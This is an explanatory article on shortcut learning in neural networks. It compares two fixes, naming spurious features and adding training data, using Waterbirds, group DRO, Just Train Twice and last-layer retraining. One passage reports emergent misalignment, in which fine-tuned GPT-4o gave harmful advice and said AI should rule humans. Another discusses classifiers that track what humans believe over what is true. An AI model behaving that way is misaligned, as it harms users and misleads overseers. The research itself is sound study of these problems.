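# Telling a model what not to learn: naming unwanted features compared with adding training data

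## Why training examples leave the intended rule open

Training an image classifier means adjusting a neural network until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. For example, a set of bird photographs labelled "waterbird" or "landbird" might show nearly all the waterbirds over water and nearly all the landbirds over land. A network can then match most of the labels by using either the bird or the background. The developer wants it to use the bird, but the labels don't specify this, and a network that uses the background will fail on a duck standing in a wood. Developers can prevent this in two broad ways. They can identify the background to the training procedure as something the model should not rely on (naming the feature), or they can change the training set, for instance by adding more ducks in woods, until the background no longer predicts the answer (adding data).

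### The basic terms

The bird example is a standard test in the field. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenes from another, using oceans and lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.

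Much of the vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The *intended rule* (the paper's term is "intended solution") is how the developer wants the model to get from input to answer, here by judging the bird. A *core feature* is a property of the input that the intended rule uses, such as the shape of the beak. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of the intended rule. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature. It can go unnoticed because it scores well on test data drawn the same way as the training data, but it fails when the spurious feature no longer predicts the answer.

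Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a developer sorting the same photographs by habitat would need the background, and the bird's features would be spurious.

A *group* is the set of examples that share an answer and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background type. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It matters because a model can rely on a shortcut and still have high average accuracy. A classifier that used only the background would get about 95% of Waterbirds test images right if they had the same mix of groups as the training images. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (a ResNet-50) on the dataset, it fitted every training image and reached 97.3%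 average test accuracy, but 60.0% on the worst group. They found the same pattern in a text dataset where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" and "nobody" are correlated with contradiction in that dataset, and a language model with 82.5% average accuracy got 65.7% on its worst group.

These baselines vary with the training recipe. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and got 74.1% on the worst group, so a difference of a few points between papers means little.

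### What the training data cannot settle

Geirhos and colleagues give a toy case in which the training examples leave the choice of rule open. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. The task can be solved by shape, by location or, because the moons are smaller, by counting white pixels. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners. More images of the same kind would still have fitted all three rules.

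One might hope that realistic data, with their noise and exceptions, give the game away. In general they don't. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, work through an example with a yes-or-no answer and two features, which can be thought of as the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. The training data look like this:

| Which features match the answer | Share of examples |
| --- | --- |
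| Both | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two different causal accounts produce exactly this table. In the first, shape is the stable feature. The answer follows shape 75% of the time everywhere, while colour matches the answer 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other, which averages to 85%. In the second, colour is the stable feature. The answer follows colour 85% of the time everywhere, while shape matches the answer 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, which averages to 75%. Under both accounts, the share of examples where both features match the answer is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, and the other rows agree too. A learner given only inputs and answers therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, even though the rule that will keep working is different in each. Lin and colleagues prove that for any training distribution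 of this type, another account yields the same distribution with different stable features.

Alavi gives a short proof that this ambiguity limits a classifier's accuracy. It can be illustrated with photographs in which bird and background disagree, such as a duck in a forest. That photograph should be labelled a waterbird if the bird is the core feature, and a landbird if the background is. A classifier gives each photograph only one label, so it is right under exactly one of these two interpretations. Its accuracies on such photographs under the two interpretations therefore add up to 100%, and under at least one of them it scores 50% or less, however many examples it was trained on.

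Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment, on coloured digits where the label follows shape and on a mirror-image dataset where it follows colour. In both tests, the spurious feature's agreement with the label dropped to 10%. One method, which tries to infer from a first model's behaviour which hidden conditions the examples came from, scored 67% on the first dataset and 18% on the mirror image. Ordinary training scored 15% and 80%. Only a method that was given which half of the data each example came from did reasonably well on both (66% and 85%). That information reveals the spurious feature, which is the one whose agreement with the label changes between the two halves. Methods said to find shortcuts from the training data alone therefore rely on an assumption about what shortcuts are like, and that assumption can be false.

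Waterbirds is a milder case than the digits example. Its 56 waterbirds on land are labelled "waterbird", so the bird predicts the label perfectly, while the background predicts it only 95% of the time. A learner that assumed the most predictive feature was the intended one would get Waterbirds right. In the digits example, the same learner would choose colour, which is wrong under the first account. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that a spurious feature can even match the label in every training example.

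When the intended rule predicts better than the shortcut, more data of the same kind can help, up to a point. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the data. Each rule takes a fixed number of bits to state, plus extra bits per example for whatever it fails to predict. Suppose the shortcut takes S bits to state and s extra bits per example, and the intended rule takes C and c, with C larger than S. The intended rule gives the shorter description once the number of examples exceeds (C − S)/(s − c). If the shortcut predicts just as well as the intended rule, s − c is zero and no amount of data makes the intended rule's description shorter.

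Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, and the dataset sizes at which trained networks switched features correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. Some of their images carried a small watermark that revealed which source the image came from. With enough data, the networks switched from the digit's shape to memorised watermarks, which predicted the training answers better but would be useless on images from a new source. Large real datasets contain many features like this, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that scaling a dataset up by orders of magnitude does not remove them.

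### Why networks take the shortcut when the core feature would do

In Waterbirds, the bird predicts every label, yet the network still relies on the background. This is partly because of how gradient descent works, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced the problem in a model that only adds up weighted inputs. Each example consists of 300 numbers. One, the core feature, always equals the answer, which is +1 or −1. Another has the same sign as the answer in 90% of the training examples and is ten times as large. The rest are noise. A model that put all its weight on the core feature would never make a mistake. The trained model got all 1,000 training examples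 right but scored under 40% on test data where the larger number had the same sign as the answer only 10% of the time.

The explanation depends on the *margin*, the distance by which an example falls on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. When a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Because the shortcut's number is ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it adds as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The shortcut is wrong for 10% of the examples, and the model fits those by memorising their noise, which takes little weight when there are so many noise inputs. The memorised noise doesn't help with new exceptions, where accuracy was about 30%. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the shortcut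 is large enough and the exceptions rare enough. They also prove that, with fewer inputs than examples, a model that gives all examples the same margin must rely on the core feature alone. This is decent evidence that the preference for large margins causes the reliance on the shortcut, at least in linear models.

The Waterbirds results look similar. After a single pass through the data, Sagawa and colleagues' network got 7.1% of the worst group right in training and 6.7% in testing. After 300 passes, it got 100% right in training and 60.0% in testing. The network probably picked up the background first, then fitted the exceptions partly by memorising them.

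A separate mechanism is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. In one of their tests, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one always with a truck. Either half alone predicts the answer perfectly. The trained networks relied only on the digit, and replacing the photographs at random left their accuracy unchanged. A preference for large margins cannot explain this, because a boundary that used both halves would have had a larger margin than the one the networks found. In artificial data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the answer less well than the complex ones.

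It is less clear how far this generalises. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies spectral analysis to networks trained on the digit-and-photograph task and reports that their leading components do pick up the photograph. A network may therefore contain a feature that its predictions don't use. The optimiser, the procedure for updating the weights, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small batch of examples, with a newer optimiser called Muon, on digits that carry a spurious pixel. SGD's bias towards the dominant feature helped when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, this bias hurt, and Muon did better because it learns features more evenly.

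### A proof that the shortcut crowds out the signal

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, show mathematically that when a model learns a spurious feature first, the core feature may not catch up later. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct answer is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two: +1 if they differ, −1 if they are the same. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the answer in all but a small share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The model is a two-layer neural network trained by ordinary SGD.

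Neither of the first two numbers is correlated with the answer by itself, but the third is. The weights on the third number, the shortcut, therefore get a head start by a factor of roughly the square root of d, and they grow exponentially fast. The weights that compute the XOR (the signal) also grow, but from much further behind. Once the shortcut classifies the majority of examples by a wide margin, the error on those examples is close to zero, so they barely change any weights, including the signal's. The signal's growth becomes exponentially small in the size of the margin, and the exceptions are too rare to make up for it. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples where the shortcut agrees with the answer and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens with about as many examples as would be enough to learn the XOR without the shortcut.

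The proof covers only the case where λ shrinks towards zero as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a fixed share of exceptions are more hopeful. With 100 inputs and enough exceptions, the shortcut's weights overshot and fell back, and after about 500 steps several neurons had learned the XOR, though others still carried the spurious feature. An idealised calculation for a single neuron gives the signal's growth rate as 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. On that estimate, a tenfold cut in exceptions makes the signal grow about four times more slowly. Photographs of birds are very different from XOR, but the calculation suggests why a few dozen ducks in the woods might not be enough.

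### Language models

Developers usually adapt a language model by *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Those examples also leave the rule open, and the candidate rules can differ much more than a rule about birds and a rule about their backgrounds. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models including OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. These examples fit a narrow rule, to put flaws in code, and a broad one, to act against the interests of whoever is asking. The fine-tuned GPT-4o went beyond the narrow rule, sometimes giving harmful advice or declaring that AI should rule over humans in response to questions unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called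 *emergent misalignment*. Here the developer would want to rule out a general trait of the model's behaviour, and no part of the input corresponds to that trait as the water corresponds to the shortcut in a bird photograph.

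## What naming a feature tells a model and what adding data tells it

Training reduces a model's *loss*, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels. A developer who wants to exclude a shortcut can therefore change the loss or the examples. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes six methods that let a user correct an image classifier's reasons as well as its answers. Some turn the user's correction into an extra term in the loss, and others turn it into extra images.

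*Naming* a feature means identifying it to the training procedure, by a label, a mark, an internal direction or a description, so that the model does not learn to rely on it. The inputs and answers can stay the same. *Adding data* means changing the training set, with new or edited examples, until the feature no longer predicts the answer. The developer does not have to identify the feature to the training procedure.

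### Cases near the line

Many methods have something of both:

| Method | Must someone identify the feature? | Does the training set change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for relying on the marked background | Yes | No |
| Group labels | Yes | No |
| Background swap | Yes | Yes |
| New photographs from many places | No | Yes |

A group label records the bird and background in a photograph, such as a waterbird on land, but adds no photographs. One way to use these labels is to multiply each example's loss by one over its group's share of the data. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies this method in detail. In the Waterbirds dataset, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of about 86. All four combinations of bird and background then count equally, so the background no longer predicts the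 answer in the weighted data. This is much like copying the 56 photographs many times, so it only works if the data already include some waterbirds on land.

Some methods use a named feature to create new training data. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, cut animals out of wildlife photographs taken by fixed cameras and pasted each one onto a background from another camera. Someone first had to decide that the background was the problem, but the model just trains on more photographs. CounterExamples, one of the six methods that Friedrich and colleagues compared, similarly turns a user's mark on an irrelevant region into new training images. Both count as adding data because they change the training set. But they address only the features that someone has named, since any feature that nobody thought to edit still predicts the answer.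 Collecting new photographs from many places avoids this limit, because nobody has to list what varies between them.

### Three features that always agree

A small linear model shows the difference. Each example has a core feature c and two spurious features, s₁ and s₂. All three are +1 or −1, and all three equal the answer in every training example. The model predicts the answer as a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, w₁ and w₂. It fits the training data perfectly whenever the weights add up to 1, so many different sets of weights fit. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the *minimum-norm solution*, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here gives each feature a weight of one third.

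| What the developer does | What the weights must satisfy | Minimum-norm weights on c, s₁, s₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | w + w₁ + w₂ = 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Names s₁ and forces its weight to zero | w₁ = 0 and w + w₂ = 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Adds an example where only s₁ is flipped | w₁ = 0 and w + w₂ = 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Adds an example where s₁ and s₂ are both flipped | w = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

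A feature is "flipped" when it has the opposite sign to the answer. An example with only s₁ flipped requires w − w₁ + w₂ = 1, and subtracting this from the original condition gives w₁ = 0. An example with both flipped requires w − w₁ − w₂ = 1, and adding this to the original condition gives w = 1.

Naming s₁ and flipping s₁ alone have the same effect. Both leave c and s₂ tied and raise the weight on s₂ from 1/3 to 1/2. In a similar example from *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020), removing one spurious feature raises the other's weight from 2/3 to 1. Alavi proves for two kinds of linear classifier that edits which randomise some of the shortcuts set the weights on those shortcuts to zero and leave the other weights in the same proportions.

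The example with both features flipped removes s₂, although nobody listed it, but only in combination with the preference for small weights. Without that preference, weights of 1, 5 and −5 would fit the data equally well, and they would go badly wrong on a new case where only s₁ is flipped. Two added examples, one flipping each spurious feature, would settle the weights at 1, 0 and 0 without the preference. In either case, the data could not distinguish a third spurious feature from c if that feature was never flipped. Adding data can therefore exclude features that nobody listed, but only if they vary in the added examples.

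Gao and colleagues calculate how much variation this can take. In their linear model, many features depend on the camera's location. Some of these, such as habitat, help to identify animals everywhere, while others only happen to correlate with certain animals at particular locations. Each camera provides only one combination of these features, however many photographs it takes, so only a new camera acts like a new equation for their weights. Let E be the extra error, on new cameras, of a model that ignores location entirely. With D cameras and p location features, where D is less than p, ordinary training has an expected extra error of at least E × (1 − D/p), even with unlimited photographs per camera.

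The simulations used 5 useful location features and 500 spurious ones. By this formula, 100 cameras would leave at least 80% of E. If the developer randomises the 500 spurious features, the model has only the 5 useful ones left to learn. Once there are enough cameras for those, the bound on the extra error falls roughly as log D / D. Correctly naming the spurious features can therefore replace a great deal of data collection.

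### The argument for naming

The case for naming can be set out as an argument:

1. The training data fit both the intended rule and the shortcut.
2. Developers cannot get examples that separate the two rules, or cannot see the failure before the model is in use.
3. A person can recognise the feature that the shortcut relies on.
4. Training can stop the model from using that feature.
5. Therefore the model will learn the intended rule.

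There is good evidence that several rules often fit the same training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that arbitrary choices in training can have large effects in a new setting even when they leave ordinary test accuracy unchanged. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) looked for alternative rules by training several models on the same data, with a penalty that pushed each to depend on different aspects of the input. For answering questions about photographs, this produced three models that gave identical answers on most training and validation examples but relied on different visual clues.

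The objection is that the data often fit the shortcut only approximately. In Waterbirds, the 56 exceptions are evidence for classifying by the bird rather than the background, but training still tends to produce a model that relies on the background. Giving the exceptions more weight may then be enough to correct this.

Anyone can photograph ducks in woods, so the premise that separating examples are unavailable is false in that case. The essay *discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a case where the premise might be true. One classifier sorts statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart people would think them true. The two agree on every statement that people can reliably check, and people can label only those statements. In a harder version of the problem, the developer has no inputs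 on which the classifiers disagree. In an easier version, the developer has such inputs but doesn't know the right answers.

This premise is also in tension with the next one. Someone who can recognise a feature can often vary it, as the background swap shows. For both premises to hold, the developer must recognise the feature but be unable either to edit it or to say what the right answer is after the edit. That happens, but it is a much narrower case than a model having learned a shortcut.

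Recognising an unwanted feature may also depend on data that separates it from the intended one. The essay describes an experiment in which researchers found gender-related features inside a small language model and removed them (concept ablation). A commenter objected that the researchers had interpreted those features using a large general collection of text, which probably contained examples that separate gender from profession. The author replied that the ambiguous examples alone would very likely have been enough, since some of the features respond only to female pronouns. This is plausible for gender, but the author expected subtler features to be harder to recognise this way.

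The author also doubts that people can always recognise the unwanted feature. With the two classifiers of statements, a person would have to tell an internal feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans", which may be just as hard as telling the classifiers apart. The author is more hopeful about a classifier that should report what is really going on in a vault but relies on what the security cameras show, because a person would only have to judge whether the output depends on the cameras. Friedrich and colleagues give a general reason for some optimism, which is that wrong reasons tend to be easier to point out than right ones. Most of an image is usually irrelevant, so a user can mark an irrelevant part without knowing exactly what matters.

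In a linear model, the developer can prevent the use of a named feature by deleting it. Preventing the use of shortcuts is harder when the developer can list some core features but can't sort the rest into useful and spurious. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyse general penalties on those unsorted features. A penalty on squared weights shrinks the weights of both shortcuts and useful features. A penalty on absolute weights favours using few features, so if a useful feature and a shortcut always agree, it can keep the shortcut and drop the useful one. These results don't count against naming a feature exactly, because the shortcut in this setting isn't individually named.

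Both approaches have practical difficulties. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) notes that training deep networks on edited examples is straightforward, but how to use people's marks effectively is less clear. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) prefer penalizing marked features to editing inputs, because editing requires separate rules for each domain. They also prefer a penalty to deleting the features outright, because people's marks can be imprecise.

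Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it also requires that no third rule fits the data. In the three-feature example, s₁ is correctly named and completely removed, but the model still puts half its weight on s₂.

Ross and colleagues built a dataset of five-by-five-pixel images in which only two rules predict the class. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Without a penalty, the network consistently learned the corner rule. When they penalised it for relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule, and when they blocked both rules, it did no better than guessing. Teney and colleagues' experiments suggest that real vision datasets contain many more than two predictive features, so naming one unwanted feature usually leaves several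 others that the model can use.

The third rule can be another shortcut or an incomplete version of the intended rule. Khani and Liang give an example of the latter with two core features, z₁ and z₂, where the correct answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s is 1 and the answer is 2. Without s, the minimum-norm model has a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, it has a weight of 1 on both z₁ and s, which is equivalent to weights of 2 on z₁ and α on z₂. If α is between 0 and 4, these weights are closer to the correct ones, so removing the spurious feature makes the model worse.

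### The argument for adding data

The parallel argument for adding data is that developers can get examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, that those examples are labeled correctly, that the model will fit them by using the core feature, and that every other available shortcut also varies in them. The first and last points were covered earlier. The labels can also be wrong, and the model can fit the examples without using the core feature.

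Wrong labels are a particular risk with edited examples. A *false accept* is an edited example that someone keeps with its old answer even though the edit changed the true answer. Suppose an edit in the three-feature example should flip only s₁ but also flips c. Keeping the old answer requires −w − w₁ + w₂ = 1. Together with the original condition, this gives w₂ = 1, and the minimum-norm weights are 0, 0 and 1, so one bad example moves all the weight onto s₂.

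Alavi proves a similar result for classifiers that maximise the margin. In a simulation with otherwise noiseless data, one false accept among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. The result depends on the remaining shortcuts predicting the answer perfectly. One genuine example where such a shortcut predicts the wrong answer puts some weight back on the core feature, and a penalty on large weights also helps.

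Edits with correct labels can also mislead a model. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) considers edits that change the answer by changing only some of the core features. The unedited core features then look spurious, because they stay the same while the answer changes. For instance, if people always turn "this sentence follows from that one" into "it doesn't follow" by inserting a negation, a model trained on the results will rely on negation alone.

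A model can also fit the new examples by memorising them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on Waterbirds features, with extra weight on the rare groups. A small model had 26.6% test error on its worst group, while models large enough to fit every training example had at least 42.4%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports classifiers that were often perfect on the rare groups in training but poor on them in testing. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorising to a small set of neurons that matter a lot for the rare training examples but very little for the common ones.

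The number of exceptions makes a big difference. In artificial data where the spurious feature disagreed with the answer half the time, Sagawa and colleagues found that large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones. This suggests that a developer should add enough exceptions to make them hard to memorise.

Even perfectly balanced data doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore a spurious feature when the model has more features than training examples. Khani and Liang show this with two examples. The first has z₁ = 1 and answer 1, and the second has z₂ = 1 and answer 0. The spurious feature is 1 in both, so it gives no information about which answer is right. The minimum-norm model still gives it a weight of 1/3, because using it reduces the overall norm of the weights.

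### What a name is worth as labelled data grow

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, offer a way to measure how much a name helps. They treat it as a constraint on the model's explanations, for example that the output should barely change when the background does. Let H be the set of all models that training could produce, and H′ the subset that obeys the constraint up to some tolerance. The goodness of the constraint with n labelled examples is

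G = [Rₙ(H) − Rₙ(H′)] + [err(h) − err(h′)]

Here h and h′ are the most accurate models in H and H′, and err is the error rate on new examples. Rₙ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well, on average, the best-fitting model in a set can match n random labels. A set that can match random labels easily needs more data before a model's training accuracy is a good estimate of its accuracy on new examples.

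The first bracket is the reduction in complexity, which is never negative because H′ is a subset of H. The second is the change in the best achievable error, which is never positive because the best model in H′ cannot be better than the best model in H. The definition assumes unlimited examples with explanations. With only k such examples, Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the error includes some slack in how well the model obeys the constraint on new inputs, and this slack can shrink as k grows.

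As n grows, both complexities typically fall towards zero, and so does the difference between them, but the second bracket doesn't depend on n. For linear models whose weight vector has length at most 1, the standard bound on complexity is 1/√n. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with many evenly spread inputs, knowing the right direction of the weights to within 30 degrees roughly halves this bound. Suppose the constraint also excludes the best model, which raises the lowest achievable error by 0.02. If we treat the bounds as the actual complexities, G is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 with 100 labelled examples and 0.005 − 0.02 = −0.015 with 10,000. G reaches zero at 625 examples, and from there the constraint is no longer worthwhile.

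Their experiments are consistent with this. Constraints helped most when labels were scarce, and on an artificial task with plenty of labels, a method without constraints did equally well. On real text, the constrained method beat the alternatives in most settings, even though some constraints came from crude rules such as checking a restaurant review for the word "delicious".

However, G measures error on new examples drawn the same way as the training data, where a shortcut still works. In the earlier example, a digit's colour matches the answer 85% of the time and its shape matches it 75% of the time. Forbidding colour raises the best achievable error from 15% to 25%, so with enough labels G approaches −0.10, even if shape is what the developer wants the model to use. G doesn't measure the benefit of excluding a shortcut that will later fail, and that benefit needn't shrink as the data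 grow. In the three-feature example, a million more training examples in which all the features agree would leave the weights at one third each, and naming s₁ would change them by the same amount as before.

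## Naming a feature by sorting the training examples into groups

The simplest way to name a spurious feature is to record its value for each training example. In the Waterbirds dataset, labelling the backgrounds sorts the training images into four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The developer then changes only how much each group counts during training.

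### Balancing the groups

The simplest method is to make all groups count equally. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) describes three ways to balance classes, which also work for groups. *Subsetting* discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the data. *Upsampling* keeps all the data, but chooses each training example by picking a group with equal probability and then an image from that group. *Upweighting*, the reweighting of the loss described earlier, has the same effect on average.

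Subsetting works surprisingly well given how much data it discards. In results collected in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), it reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on the full dataset.

Fixed weights can work poorly because a group's size doesn't show how hard the group is to learn. On MultiNLI, where words like "never" correlate with contradiction, Sagawa and colleagues got 64.8% accuracy on the worst group when they balanced the groups and 66.4% when they didn't. They attribute the lower score to too much weight on the rare group at the expense of the others.

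### Minimising the largest group loss

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), the method that Waterbirds was built to test, adjusts the weights during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO instead looks for the network weights θ that minimise

max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Only the group with the largest loss counts, so a network can't make up for failing on 56 waterbirds by doing well on 3,498 landbirds. This also protects against any change in the mix of groups at test time, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and can't exceed the largest of them.

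An algorithm that put all the weight on the current worst group at every step would be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift the weight gradually. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. At each step the algorithm multiplies q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. It then updates the network using the group losses weighted by q_g. Here is one update with made-up losses, equal starting weights and η = 0.5:

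| Group | Images | Loss | Old weight × exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.1 | 0.25 × 1.05 = 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.8 | 0.25 × 1.49 = 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.6 | 0.25 × 2.23 = 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.2 | 0.25 × 1.11 = 0.28 | 0.19 |

In ordinary training, the waterbirds on land would contribute about 11% of the total loss. After this update they contribute about 70%. As the network improves on them, their loss falls and the weight moves towards whichever group is now the worst. (The real algorithm estimates these losses from small batches.)

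Some fixed set of weights leads to the same solution if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. Sagawa and colleagues show that this can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

Group DRO has little effect on a network that can fit every training example. All four group losses are then close to zero, so the largest is too, whether the network has learned to recognise waterbirds or has memorised 56 photographs. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both gave 41.1% accuracy on the worst group.

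The remedy is strong *regularization*, which here means anything that stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or penalised large weights. On Waterbirds, the penalty was 10,000 times its usual strength. The network then has to make some mistakes, and the objective determines which group they fall in. With the heavy penalty, ordinary training got 35.7% of the rare group right in training and 21.3% in testing, compared with 60.0% in testing without regularization. Group DRO with the heavy penalty got 97.5% and 84.6%, so regularization helped only in combination with the group objective.

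Small groups still generalise worse than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. The change raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The group labels don't have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same kind of penalty. That's encouraging, although lipstick is an unusually good stand-in for gender.

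### Guessing the groups from a first model's mistakes

Labelling every training example can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, try to infer the rare examples instead. They train a first model in the ordinary way for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model in which each of these examples counts several times. They expect the first model to learn the shortcut, so its mistakes should mostly be examples where the shortcut fails.

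This is only roughly what happens. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. However, the reported rates imply that about half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model also did poorly on waterbirds in general, because they are less common than landbirds. Including the waterbirds on water helped, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without them. Replacing each mistake with a random image from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters more than the particular photographs.

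The first model also has to train long enough for its mistakes to reflect the shortcut, but not so long that it fits every training example and makes no mistakes. On Waterbirds, results were good for 40 to 60 passes through the data and worse outside that range. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof gives a minimum length for this stage in the XOR model, since the mistakes are informative only once the shortcut dominates.

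Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the length of Just Train Twice's first stage and the extra weight. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 labelled images was enough, but one half that size was not. Just Train Twice therefore reduces the amount of labelling needed, but someone still has to know what the spurious feature is to label the validation images.

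This fits the earlier coloured-digits result. If the first model had learned the intended rule, giving its mistakes more weight would push the second model towards the wrong feature, and we could detect this only with the labelled validation images.

### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far treat the network as a whole, but it helps to divide it into two parts. The early layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called its internal features, and the last layer computes the answer as a weighted sum of these numbers. If a network relies on the background, the fault might be in either part.

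Suppose the last layer receives two numbers, b for the bird and g for the background, where +1 stands for water and −1 for land. If its weights are 1 on b and 2 on g, a duck in a wood gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. This is a *readout failure*: the network represents the core feature, but the last layer gives too much weight to another feature. Changing the weights to 1 and 0 would fix it. Now suppose the early layers never computed b. A duck in a wood and a woodpecker in a wood both reach the last layer as g = −1, so they get the same output whatever the last layer's weights are. This is a *representation failure*.

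*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, is designed for readout failures:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Throw away the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of examples in which all groups are the same size.

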